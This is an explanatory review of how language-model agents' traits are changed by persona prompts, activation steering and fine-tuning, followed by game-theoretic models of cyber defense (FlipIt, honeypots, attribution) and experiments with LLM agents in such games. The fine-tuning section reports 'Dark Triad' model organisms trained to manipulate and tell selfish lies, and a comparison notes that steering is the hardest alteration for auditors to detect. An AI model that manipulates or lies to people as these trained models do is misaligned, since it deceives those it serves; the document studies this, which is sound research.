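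*LUDOBENCH* (2026) tests models on positions from the board game Ludo. Without a persona, the model Haiku captured an opponent's piece in 66 percent of positions where it could either capture or play safe. An instruction to play safely had the opposite effect, raising the rate to 88 percent. The model may have treated capturing as the safe move because it removes a threat. Most of the other personas had weak and unreliable effects. A "greedy" persona that named a concrete goal, advancing toward home, worked best, which fits the idea that agents follow a persona more reliably when it leaves less to interpret.

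Poor obedience isn't evidence of a stable trait either. If a trait is stable, a persona's effect in one game should predict its effect in another, and the effect should hold across different wordings. None of these experiments tested the same persona in more than one game. The closest test of stability is the pair of PERIL tournaments with the inventory. Both used the same game, and their results still agreed only weakly.

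Persona effects don't establish a stable trait, but they do reveal something about the model. The same six risk personas moved GPT-5-nano by 50.5 points and GPT-5.4-nano by 98.2. Since the instructions were the same, the difference must come from how each model turns words into choices. *Persona Vectors in Games* points out that prompting treats the model as a black box, so prompting alone gives little insight into that process.

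## Traits changed inside the model

A persona prompt works only through the text a model reads. Researchers can also change a trait without adding text, by altering the model's internal activity while it runs or by training the model further.

### Activation steering step by step

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Such a list is a vector, so researchers can add and subtract these lists. Activation steering changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. To make a model more altruistic, for example, a researcher would:

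1. Collect altruistic and selfish responses to the same questions.
2. Record the activations at one layer for each response, and average them separately for the two sets.
3. Subtract the selfish average from the altruistic average. The result is the steering vector, v.
4. Add a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer whenever the model generates new text, so that h becomes h + αv.

Suppose a model had only two numbers per token. If the altruistic average is (3, 5) and the selfish average is (3, 1), then their difference, v, is (0, 4). The first number in v is 0 because the two averages have the same first number. With α = 0.5, adding αv to an activation of (2, 2) gives (2, 4).

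*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used an early version of the method that took the difference between two prompts, such as one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. The texts in each pair differed only in the final answer letter. Free-form responses differ in more ways, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that differences in length, syntax or answer format can end up in the vector. For example, if the altruistic responses were longer, v would partly be a vector for long responses.

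### Strength and damage

A positive α pushes the model toward the trait, a negative α pushes it away, and a larger magnitude makes the change stronger. At α = 0 the model runs normally. The same α can be mild in one model and strong in another, because the typical size of activations varies between layers and models (*How Far Can You Steer?*, 2026). The effect of a given α also depends on whether v is scaled to a length of 1, which only some researchers do.

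A large α damages the output, probably because it pushes activations outside the range that the later layers normally handle. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measured this in Llama-3-8B with a vector for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma:

| α | Probability of cooperating | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.5% | Coherent |
| 0 | 39.3% | Normal (no steering) |
| +10 | 82.1% | Visibly degraded |
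| +20 | About 95% | Repetitive |

The probabilities come from the model's next-word distribution, which still shows a clear preference when the model can no longer write a sensible sentence. A study that reported only these probabilities would overstate how far the model can usefully be steered.

A more precise method, called clamping, sets the activations' component along v to a fixed value, at one layer and only at the point of decision. Clamping moved the probability of cooperation between 0 and 92.5 percent while the text stayed fluent.

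### Altruism in six games

*Persona Vectors in Games* (March 2026) steered Qwen 2.5-7B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping coworkers. Qwen answered each one under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers for altruism from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the selfish one less than 50. They built a steering vector from these pairs and added it at layer 20 of 28, without giving the steered model any persona prompts.

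The model then played six single-round games. In the dictator game, it divided $100 with a player who had no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the apology game, it chose how much to pay a player it had cost $100. In the trust game, the money it sent tripled, and the recipient decided how much to return. The other two were a fishing game with a shared stock that could collapse and a prisoner's dilemma.

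Without steering, Qwen gave away an average of $15 in the dictator game. Steered at α = 3, it gave as much as $55, more than half of what it had. Offers also rose in the ultimatum and apology games, and the model cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma. When explaining its choices in the dictator game, it used the word "utility" 1.5 times per response at α = −3 and 0.02 times at α = 3.

Steering away from altruism worked less well. The model became slightly more selfish as α fell to −2, but at lower values its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. The researchers suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. The average gift of $15 may partly explain the weak effect, because it left little room for a decrease, but it doesn't explain why the offers rose again.

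### When words and moves diverge

In the apology game, the altruism rating of the model's responses tripled between α = 0 and α = 5, while the amount it offered rose by only 50%. The researchers built a forgiveness vector in the same way and tested it in eight scenarios, where the gap was wider. In one, the model could pay $5 to take $15 from a player who had grabbed more than their share.

Steering with a positive α made the model's responses sound more forgiving in every game. But its choices became less forgiving in the trust, punishment and partner-choice games, so reading only the explanations there would have been misleading. Strongly steered responses in the trust game talked about rebuilding confidence and recommended sending a small amount, around $30. Without steering, the model more often sympathized with the partner's difficulties and focused on what it could gain by investing.

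Sending a small sum first is arguably a sensible way to forgive a partner who has cheated before, so part of the divergence may come from measuring forgiveness in dollars. The ratings also have a weakness, because GPT-4.1-mini both selected the responses used to build the vectors and scored the results.

### Own conduct and expectations of others

A persona prompt can change both a player's values and its expectations of others. To separate the two, the researchers built more vectors from instructions to expect others to be generous or selfish, and forgiving or unforgiving. They then asked Qwen to predict the other player's move, such as how much Qwen would receive in a dictator game.

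The expectation vectors changed these predictions more than the altruism and forgiveness vectors did, and more consistently in the intended direction. The model's representations of its own behavior and of others' behavior therefore seem to be partly separate. If so, a developer could in principle adjust an agent's trust in its opponents without making it more generous. But the expectation vectors were built from text about other people, which gives them an advantage on questions about other people. A stronger test would check whether they leave the model's own giving unchanged.

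### From one game to another

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector built from one game also affects play in others. They had Llama-3.1-8B play the dictator game under prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish", and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into simpler features. They then built the vector from the features that best distinguished the two conditions.

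In the trust game, the model invested 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent with the vector at α = 1, and 2.8 percent at α = −1. The vector also worked in both directions in the ultimatum game and a public goods game, so negative steering is not always weak. It had almost no effect on three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, which suggests it doesn't simply make the model write larger or smaller numbers.

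Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's cooperation vector worked less well in other games. It gave no reliable control in matching pennies. In the Stag Hunt, it moved the model towards hunting hare, the cautious choice that doesn't rely on the other player, whereas a vector for general cooperativeness should have moved it towards hunting stag. When they repeated the extraction with new prompts, they got a vector nearly perpendicular to the first, and clamping along it had little effect. A name such as "cooperation" or "altruism" is therefore a hypothesis that researchers need to test in more than one game.

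### Training on personality questionnaires

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. It changes the model more permanently because it alters the weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model processes text. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, used fine-tuning to give models the three antisocial traits that psychologists call the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy.

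The team first studied 318 people, who filled in questionnaires and completed behavioral tasks. The models later took only some of the same tests:

| Measure | Type | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Short Dark Triad | Personality questionnaire | People and models |
| Empathy scale | Questionnaire | People and models |
| Moral dilemmas | Hypothetical choices | People and models |
| Sender–receiver task | Choice to lie or tell the truth to another player | People and models |
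| Balloon and gambling tasks | Risk-taking against chance | People only |
| FlipIt | Strategic game between an attacker and a defender | People only |

FlipIt is the only adversarial game in the list. The sender–receiver task resembles a game, but its payoffs depend directly on whether the sender lies. The sender therefore doesn't need to anticipate the receiver's response, which makes the task closer to a dictator game.

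The training data consisted of questionnaire items with extreme answers. For instance, the model learned to agree strongly that it is wise to flatter important people. The Machiavellian set had 36 items, the narcissistic set 40 and the psychopathic set 64, although OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the psychopathic items for its models. The team reworded some items so that half the correct answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", which kept models from learning to agree with everything. They trained eight versions of each of seven models, including versions with the opposite traits. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and four OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families.

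These are the average results on the later tests:

| Test | Untrained | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism score (1–5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 |
| Accepts harm that does no greater good | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% |
| Accepts harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Honest when it helps the other, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 2.02 |

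The traits carried over to tasks outside the training data, but less strongly as the tasks became less like questionnaires. The type of training explained 65 percent of the variation in overall Dark Triad scores, 49 percent in the moral dilemmas, 32 percent in selfish lies and 5 percent in honesty that helped the other player. The training didn't separate the three traits cleanly, since even the narcissistic and psychopathic versions scored highest on Machiavellianism.

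Lulla and colleagues argue that the trained models mirror antisocial people. One of their reasons is that the narcissistic versions lied most, and lying also predicted narcissism in the human sample. But that human pattern is weak, because their statistical model predicted narcissism in held-out participants less accurately than guessing the average would have (a cross-validated R² of −0.09).

The team also stresses that the data contained no instructions to deceive or harm anyone. But the system prompt used in training described a research model simulating personality profiles, with instructions to emulate their behavior. The models may have learned partly to play a character, as they would with a persona prompt.

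None of this shows how the trained models would play against an opponent. Lulla and colleagues left FlipIt out because single-question tests can't reproduce its round-by-round feedback. A program that returned each round's result, as in the repeated games described earlier, could have supplied that feedback. The trained models might still have struggled, because they had adapted so closely to short answers that they followed other instructions poorly. Among people, FlipIt performance barely improved predictions of Dark Triad scores.

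### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

The three methods differ in who can use them, how long they last and how an auditor could detect them:

| Method | Access needed | Persistence | What an auditor would need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Control of the prompt | While the text remains in the prompt | The complete prompt, including hidden system instructions |
| Steering | The model's activations | While a program adds the vector | The program that runs the model, or its activations |
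| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a provider's training service | In every conversation with that version | The training records, or the original weights for comparison |

Steering can be the hardest method to notice because it changes neither the prompt nor the stored weights. In a repeated game, its effects can also continue after the steering vector is removed, because the moves the model made under steering stay in the history.

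An auditor with access to a model's activations could look for a trait directly. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, prompts that encouraged altruism shifted Qwen's activations along the altruism vector, so the same vector can help detect a persona. But detecting an instruction doesn't show how much it affects the model's choices. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) could use activations to identify almost perfectly which instruction a model had received, such as to avoid risk or to dislike inequality, but the instructions' effects on its choices ranged from slight to very large.

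No method always has the largest effect. In Llama 2 13B, Panickssery and colleagues found that steering alone had a larger effect than a system prompt alone on four of seven behaviors and a smaller effect on the other three. Combining the two often increased the effect. For example, the average probability of choosing an immediate reward over a better long-term one was 49 percent with neither, 66 percent with steering, 81 percent with a prompt and 94 percent with both. For personality traits, *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that prompts with examples outperformed both steering and fine-tuning.

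### What a small model can show about frontier systems

The Qwen results, which come from one small model, refute the idea that a model's explanations always reveal how its strategy has changed. They can't show how often explanations fail to do so in other models, or whether α = 3 at a comparable layer would have a similar effect there. The games were also anonymous and lasted a single round, so they don't show how a steered model would respond to retaliation.

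Closely related models can respond differently to the same internal change. Ferraz and colleagues compared the base version of a Qwen2.5 model with the version trained to follow instructions. The two versions made the same choice in 555 of 576 presentations of simple games. The researchers then strengthened the activations associated with the payoff advantage of one action. In games where both players had a dominant action, this pushed both versions towards the dominant action, but the effect was about four times as strong in the instruction-trained version. The versions' choices alone would not have revealed this difference. A Llama model showed no consistent effect in these games.

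It is also unclear how the effects of steering depend on model size. When asked for an immediate answer in the prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3-8B almost always defected, unlike Llama-3-70B. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a similar surge towards cooperation in the late layers of both models, but the final layer mostly reversed it in the smaller one. They tested steering only on Llama-3-8B.

The Dark Triad study covers larger commercial models, though newer models are now more capable than all of them. Outside researchers can repeat its training on any model whose provider offers fine-tuning. Only the developer of a closed frontier model, or someone the developer gives access to, can repeat the steering experiments on that model.

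## Game-theoretic models of cyber conflict

People who defend computer systems have to decide which to protect, how often to replace passwords, and how to respond when they aren't sure who attacked them. Game theorists have modelled each of these decisions as a game, and researchers now have language-model agents play such games. The game-theoretic models predict what players would do if they cared only about the payoffs and reasoned correctly.

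### Which server to defend

Suppose a company has two servers. Server A is worth 3 and server B is worth 1, both to the company and to an attacker. The defender can guard only one of them, and the attacker chooses a target at the same time. An attack succeeds only on the unguarded server, and the attacker then gains what the defender loses:

| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | 0 | 1 |
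| Defender guards B | 3 | 0 |

As in matching pennies, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so each player must randomize so that the other's two options are equally good. If the defender guards A with probability p, an attack on A gains 3(1 − p) on average and an attack on B gains p. These are equal when p = 3/4.

If the attacker chooses A with probability q, the defender loses 1 − q on average by guarding A and 3q by guarding B. These losses are equal at q = 1/4. In equilibrium, the defender guards A three times out of four, the attacker chooses A only one time out of four, and the value of the game is 3/4.

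The attacker usually targets the less valuable server because the defender usually guards A, the more valuable one. If A were worth 9, the defender would guard it 90 percent of the time and the attacker would target it 10 percent of the time.

An attacker who always chooses A gains an average of 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 per round against the equilibrium defender, the same as with the equilibrium mix. But a defender who notices the habit can guard A every round, and the attacker then gains nothing. A defender who always guards A can also be exploited, but loses less, because an informed attacker chooses B and gains 1 per round instead of 3/4.

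With the 3/4 mix, the defender's expected loss is 3/4 even if the attacker is irrational or wants something else, provided the defender has valued the servers correctly and guarding always works. The prediction that attackers will choose A only a quarter of the time is less reliable, because it also depends on attackers expecting the defender to exploit any pattern in their choices.

The order of moves can matter too. Zhu distinguishes games in which both sides choose at once from those in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker observes it. Announcing the 3/4 mix does not increase this defender's expected loss. But an attacker who can see which server is protected today will attack the other one, so the defender can do no better than guard A and lose 1.

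### When to retake a system

An intruder may control a system for a long time before its owner notices. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a contest between two players for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time, but each move lowers that player's payoff. The defender might reset the password or reinstall the server, while the attacker has to break in again. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who was in control only by moving. The move is wasted if that player already had control.

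Each player's payoff is

fraction of time in control − cost per move × moves per unit of time.

Suppose each player scores one point per day of control, and each move deducts 1 point from the defender or 1.5 points from the attacker. Both move at fixed intervals from a random starting time, the defender every 3 days and the attacker every 4.5. The attacker then moves in two-thirds of the defender's intervals and keeps control for half of such an interval on average. The attacker therefore has control one-third of the time and the defender two-thirds. Moves deduct an average of 1/3 point per day from each player, so the defender nets 1/3 point per day and the attacker nets zero.

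These intervals are the Nash equilibrium for fixed-interval play. The player with the higher move cost earns zero in this equilibrium. If the costs are equal, each player has control half the time and both earn zero, because their moves cost as much as their control is worth.

The defender can do better by moving slightly more often than every 3 days. A break-in then gives the attacker less than 1.5 days of control on average, which is worth less than the break-in costs, so the attacker should give up. If the defender can commit to this schedule and the attacker knows it, the defender's payoff approaches 2/3, twice the equilibrium payoff. Without a commitment, the schedule isn't stable, because once the attacker has left, the defender is tempted to save money by moving less often, which gives the attacker a reason to return.

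So far, the model has assumed that the attacker doesn't know when the defender moves. But van Dijk and colleagues point out that someone with a stolen password can find out when it changes by trying to log in. An attacker who learns the time of the defender's last move can strike immediately after each scheduled reset and stay in control almost all the time. To deter this attacker, a defender who keeps to fixed intervals must move more often than every 1.5 days, so that control for a whole interval is worth less than the cost of a break-in.

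Random timing makes it less useful for the attacker to know when the defender last moved. If the defender's waiting times follow an exponential distribution, a move is equally likely in the next hour no matter how long ago the last one was. In simulations, the defender did even better by adding a fixed wait after each move before the random one. The table compares the defender's payoffs at costs of 1 and 1.5. The attacker earns nothing in any of these cases.

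| Defender's timing | What the attacker knows | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 days | Only the costs | 0.33 |
| Slightly more often than every 3 days | The defender's rate | Almost 0.67 |
| Slightly more often than every 1.5 days | The time of the last move | Almost 0.33 |
| Random, every 1.5 days on average | The time of the last move | 0.33 |
| Fixed wait plus random wait, about 2.7 days on average | The time of the last move | 0.63 |

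At these costs, purely random timing earns no more than fast, regular moves, but it helps when the two players' costs are equal. In that case, against an attacker who learns the time of the last move, the defender earns at most zero with fixed intervals, 0.13 with purely random timing, and 0.16 with random timing plus the fixed wait.

Keeping a defender's regular schedule secret is weak protection against an attacker who can learn from experience. Oakley and Oprea (2019), in *QFlip*, built a program that learned by trial and error and began with no information about its opponent's strategy. When it moved, it found out when the opponent had last moved. Against an opponent that moved at fixed intervals, it learned to move immediately after the opponent did.

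*FlipIt* has only one resource, while real systems typically have several, as Laszka, Horvath and colleagues (2014) note in *FlipThem*. The basic game also assumes that every move succeeds and that each day of control is worth the same. The second assumption suits an intruder who wants lasting access, but a thief who needs one hour to copy a database may find a break-in worthwhile even if the defender resets everything the next day.

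### Real systems and honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy that looks like a real computer system. An intruder who attacks it wastes effort and may reveal something about their methods. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) models the use of honeypots as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message that may or may not reveal it. The defender knows which systems are real and can present each one as real or as a honeypot. The attacker sees only how the defender presents a system, then decides whether to attack it.

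In the equilibria that Pawlick and Zhu derive, the defender labels every system the same way, whether it is real or a honeypot. The attacker learns nothing from the labels and has to rely on the share of honeypots in the network, which both players know. The defender can't be truthful in equilibrium, because attackers who trusted the labels would attack only the real systems, and the defender would then gain by swapping the labels. Always lying doesn't work either, because attackers could reverse the labels.

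In their numerical example, the attacker gains 15 from a real system, loses 22 on a honeypot and gets 0 by staying away. If h is the share of honeypots, an attack is worth

15(1 − h) − 22h = 15 − 37h

on average. This is negative when h is above 15/37, or about 40.5 percent.

The defender gets 1 when a real system is not attacked, 5 when a honeypot is attacked and −10 when an attacker compromises a real system. With 40 percent honeypots, the attacker attacks everything and the defender's average payoff is −4 per system. With 41 percent, the attacker stays away and the defender averages 0.59. The change is abrupt because there is only one type of attacker, who knows the exact share of honeypots. If there were many attackers with different payoffs or beliefs, attacks would probably fall more gradually.

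Attackers can also test for honeypots. Some honeypots run on virtual machines, for example, which take longer to carry out certain instructions. One of the tests that Pawlick and Zhu consider flags 80 percent of honeypots that the defender presents as real, but it also flags 50 percent of truthfully presented real systems. Suppose the defender presents everything as real:

| Share of honeypots | Chance that a flagged system is a honeypot | Chance that an unflagged system is a honeypot | Attacker without the test | Attacker with the test |
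|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 57% | 25% | Attacks nothing | Attacks unflagged systems |
| 35% | 46% | 18% | Attacks everything | Attacks unflagged systems |

If attackers use a test for honeypots that wrongly flags half of the real systems, it can hurt or help the defender, depending on the share of honeypots in the network. With 45 percent honeypots, the test hurts the defender, because without it the attacker would stay away from the whole network. With 35 percent, it helps the defender, because the attacker now spares the real systems that it wrongly flags. Pawlick and Zhu also found that a defender's payoff can rise when attackers become able to detect honeypots.

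The calculation in the table keeps the defender's presentation fixed, but a defender who knows about the test may want to change that presentation. Pawlick and Zhu's examples had no pure-strategy equilibrium with 40 percent honeypots and an imperfect but informative test. Pawlick and Zhu also assume that the defender knows how accurate the attacker's test is, which a real defender might have to guess.

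### When to blame an attacker

The victim of a cyberattack may try to identify the attacker, a process called attribution. A victim who knows who the attacker is may still choose not to announce it. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this choice with a model called the Blame Game, in which one player decides whether to attack and the victim then decides whether to blame the attacker publicly.

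An attacker is vulnerable to blame if exposure or a counterattack would hurt it, and invulnerable otherwise. A victim is knowledgeable if it knows which type of attacker it faces. The attacker cannot be sure whether the victim is knowledgeable.

A successful attack gains the attacker G and costs the victim L. The victim's response adds these further payoffs:

| Response | Attacker is vulnerable | Attacker is invulnerable |
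|---|---|---|
| Blame | Victim gains g, attacker loses l | Victim loses C, or c if knowledgeable |
| No blame | Victim loses n, or N if knowledgeable | Victim loses n, or N if knowledgeable |

C is the victim's loss from making an accusation it can't back up, such as damage to its reputation or further retaliation, and n is its loss from doing nothing. Edwards and colleagues assume that N is at least as large as n, because people are less forgiving of inaction when the victim knows who is responsible. They also assume that c is no larger than C, because an accusation backed by good evidence does less damage to the accuser's reputation.

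A knowledgeable victim should always blame a vulnerable attacker, and should blame an invulnerable one only if N is greater than c. A victim who isn't knowledgeable has to rely on v, the estimated probability that the attacker is vulnerable. Blaming is then worth vg − (1 − v)C on average, and silence is worth −n. Blame is better when

v > (C − n)/(g + C).

The paper's conclusion prints a different formula, but this one follows from the payoffs. If g = 2, C = 4 and n = 1, the victim should blame the attacker when v is above 50 percent. If public anger raises n to 3, the threshold falls to about 17 percent.

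It is rational for a victim to tolerate an attack in two situations. In the first, the victim knows that blame wouldn't hurt the attacker and that silence would do the victim less harm than an empty accusation. In the second, the victim is too uncertain about the attacker's vulnerability to risk an accusation.

An invulnerable attacker always attacks, since nothing the victim does afterwards can reduce its gain, G. A vulnerable attacker who expects blame attacks only if G is greater than l, the loss from being blamed. If the victim would blame only when knowledgeable, and the attacker thinks the victim is knowledgeable with probability k, the attacker attacks only if G is greater than the expected loss, kl.

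Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own ability to attribute attacks. This is true against an invulnerable attacker but seems too strong as a general claim. In their own list of equilibria, if a vulnerable attacker would gain less from attacking than it would lose from being blamed, it attacks a victim who is unlikely to blame anyone but leaves a knowledgeable victim alone. They also say that peace would be more stable if both sides improved their attribution.

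The model is used to explain several historical cases. After Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, the Syrian government didn't accuse Israel. Japan didn't accuse China directly when China stopped exporting rare earths to pressure it into releasing a detained fishing captain. In both cases, the victim knew who was responsible but had no good way to respond. In 2016, by contrast, growing public pressure led the US government to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, although President Obama doubted that public shaming would have much effect on Russia.

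These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Nobody measured N or c for Syria before the attack, and the main evidence that silence would hurt Syria less than an accusation is that Syria stayed silent. Had Syria accused Israel, a higher N could have explained that too. Edwards and colleagues present the model mainly as a way to identify the questions policymakers should ask, which is a more defensible use.

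The model covers a single round and includes all later consequences in C and c. It has only one suspect and leaves out victims who knowingly blame an innocent party.

### Deterrence with several suspects

In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible action against Iraq, the Department of Defense discovered a series of intrusions into military networks. Investigators first suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two 16-year-olds in San Francisco and an 18-year-old Israeli. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) recount this case in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, where they ask how uncertainty about who is responsible affects the incentive to attack.

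In one model of cyber conflict, at most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to strike at a time. The defender then sees an imperfect signal of whether an attack occurred and who was behind it, so it may miss an attack, perceive one that never happened or suspect the wrong attacker. Retaliating against the guilty party gives the defender a payoff of y, and retaliating against an innocent one gives y − 1. Retaliating against a suspect is therefore worthwhile if y exceeds the probability that the suspect is innocent.

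Suppose there are two potential attackers, who are equally likely to get an opportunity. The signal never gives a false alarm, but it is equally likely whichever of them attacked, so it doesn't help to identify the culprit. If attacker i uses an opportunity with probability pᵢ, Bayes' rule gives the probability that attacker 2 was responsible for a detected attack as

p₂/(p₁ + p₂).

If both attackers have a rate of 0.1, the probability that attacker 2 is responsible is 0.1/0.2 = 1/2. If attacker 1's rate rises to 0.3, that probability falls to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4, even though attacker 2's rate is still 0.1.

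This can change whom the defender punishes. With y = 0.6, the defender retaliates against anyone who is more than 40 percent likely to be guilty. At first, the defender retaliates against both attackers after detecting an attack. After attacker 1 becomes more active, the defender retaliates only against attacker 1, so attacker 2 can attack without fear of punishment. Baliga and colleagues describe this as hiding behind the more aggressive attacker. If attacker 2 then attacks more often, suspicion of attacker 1 falls.

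Because of this effect, Baliga and colleagues criticize the Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy for focusing narrowly on Russia and China, which may embolden other attackers. The same effect also gives attackers a reason to imitate whoever is already most suspected.

Better information can weaken deterrence. In one example, the defender retaliates only when at least 75 percent sure who attacked. Attacker 1 attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and attacker 2 at half. At first, one-third of attacker 1's attacks go undetected, and only attacker 2's attacks produce signals that point to attacker 2. The defender then improves detection and catches all of attacker 1's attacks, but the newly detected ones look like attacker 2's, so a signal pointing to attacker 2 may no longer make the defender sure enough to retaliate.

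A signal that points to attacker 2 now comes from attacker 2 only 38 percent of the time, so the defender stops retaliating after it. Attacker 2 no longer faces retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look like attacker 1's, so a signal that points to attacker 1 is now correct only 62 percent of the time, down from 76 percent. The defender then stops retaliating altogether, and both attackers attack whenever they can.

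Even perfect evidence can lead to more attacks. In another example, with a single attacker, a quarter of attacks begin to leave unmistakable proof. The remaining ambiguous signals are then more likely to be false alarms, so the defender is less willing to act on them. In equilibrium, the probability of an attack rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

Other improvements always strengthen deterrence in this model, including fewer false alarms and better detection that leaves the accuracy of identification unchanged. All of these results assume that attackers know how good the defender's information is and that retaliation is credible once the defender is sure enough. The model also ends with the defender's retaliation, so attackers cannot strike back, although the cost of punishing the wrong party can include fear of escalation.

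## Language models as cyber attackers and defenders

None of the studies discussed so far had language models play FlipIt or the Blame Game. Of the existing experiments, one uses simpler games that also appear in security research, another gives agents a computed equilibrium as advice, and a third trains models to imitate a program that solves a honeypot game.

### Two textbook games in five languages

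Proverbio and colleagues had pairs of agents play a single-round zero-sum game and a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each pair had two cooperative agents, two selfish agents, or one of each. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt stated the number of rounds or left it out. The team ran each configuration ten times in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B, and newer models have since replaced all four.

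Both games have uses in security research. A zero-sum game can represent an attacker deciding whether to strike and a defender deciding where to spend a monitoring budget. The prisoner's dilemma can represent organizations deciding whether to share threat warnings. They are all safer if everyone shares, but each is tempted to use the others' warnings and withhold its own.

However, the prompts called the players "Agent1" and "Agent2" rather than attacker and defender, and never mentioned a computer. The zero-sum prompt described an unspecified task with two options, and the prisoner's dilemma prompt told the usual prison story. Proverbio and colleagues kept the names neutral to avoid influencing the models, and they cite earlier work in which changing the story had little or no effect. But Lorè and Heydari found that framing had large effects. The results might therefore not hold if the prompts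 described an intrusion, so the experiment is better evidence about two abstract games than about attack and defense.

### A cooperative persona with nothing to share

The zero-sum game is matching pennies. Agent 1 wins if both agents choose the same option, and Agent 2 wins if they choose differently.

It isn't obvious what a cooperative agent should do in this game, because the two agents have nothing to gain together. Suppose the persona makes an agent count each point for its opponent as w points for itself. If the agent gets u, the opponent gets −u, so the agent values the outcome at

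u − wu = (1 − w)u.

If w is below 1, the stakes are lower but the agent should play as before. If w is 1, the agent doesn't care who wins. If w is above 1, the agent wants to lose, so two such agents are playing matching pennies with their roles swapped. No value of w gives an agent a reason to favor a particular option.

The personas nevertheless affected the results. When both agents were cooperative, Agent 1 usually had a negative average payoff, which means that the agents tended to choose different options. (If the models had taken "cooperative" as a call to coordinate, one might have expected them to choose the same option.) Pairs with a selfish agent showed a less consistent pattern. The article presents the payoffs in charts and describes them in words, and its description of the cooperative pairs shows how much depended on the language:

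| Language | Two cooperative agents |
|---|---|
| English | GPT-4o differed from the other models, and its results looked random |
| French | Llama differed from the other models, and GPT-4o's results hardly varied |
| Arabic and Mandarin | Claude differed sharply from the other models |
| Vietnamese | Agent 1 lost on average with all four models |

If Agent 1 chooses the first option with probability p, Agent 2 chooses it with probability q, and a win is worth 1 point, then Agent 1's average payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). This is zero if either agent mixes evenly, so an average near zero doesn't show that both do. An average near −1 is possible only if each agent picks one option almost every time.

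Ten games per configuration is also a small sample. Two agents that chose by tossing fair coins would produce a split of 8 to 2 or wider about 11 percent of the time. That would be six or seven of the 60 combinations of four models, five languages and three kinds of pair, so some of the differences between languages could be luck. The combinations with hardly any variation are stronger evidence, because fair coins would produce ten identical results only about once in 512 attempts.

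### Payoffs or penalties

For the prisoner's dilemma, Proverbio and colleagues print this matrix, with the row player's number first:

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Choose B | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

They label it a payoff matrix, but their prompt calls the numbers penalties and tells each agent to minimize them. Both readings produce a prisoner's dilemma, with the two options in opposite roles:

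| | Numbers as payoffs | Numbers as penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice if the other chooses A | B (10 instead of 6) | A (6 instead of 10) |
| Best choice if the other chooses B | B (2 instead of 0) | A (0 instead of 2) |
| Option that counts as defection | B | A |
| Both cooperate | 6 points each | Penalty of 2 each |
| Both defect | 2 points each | Penalty of 6 each |

The agents played the penalty version, and the article's discussion fits this, since it treats high penalties as a sign of defection.

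Cooperation is easier to sustain if the numbers are penalties than if they are payoffs. If they are payoffs, they are double the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two grim-trigger players can keep cooperating if the chance of another round, δ, is at least 1/2. If they are penalties, a defection saves 2 points once, and the retaliation then adds 4 points in every later round. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if 4δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, which requires δ to be at least 1/3.

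Overall, the agents tended to defect. They cooperated more in English and, as theory predicts, when they didn't know the number of rounds.

The effect of the personas varied by model and language. Two selfish Mistral agents had lower penalties than two cooperative ones, while Llama showed almost the opposite pattern, especially when the agents knew how many rounds they would play. Two cooperative Claude agents had the lowest penalties in English and the highest in all the other languages. In mixed pairs, GPT-4o cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin.

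The prison story may have contributed to these reversals. A "cooperative" suspect could be someone who stays loyal to the other suspect or someone who helps the police, and helping the police is defection. A selfish agent that plans ahead could also cooperate to lower its own penalties. The prompt asked only for the choice, so there are no written reasons to check.

The results section also describes a comparison between agents that knew their opponent's persona and agents that didn't. But according to the methods section, no agent knew this, and the printed prompt has no slot for it. The comparison was probably between agents that knew the number of rounds and agents that didn't.

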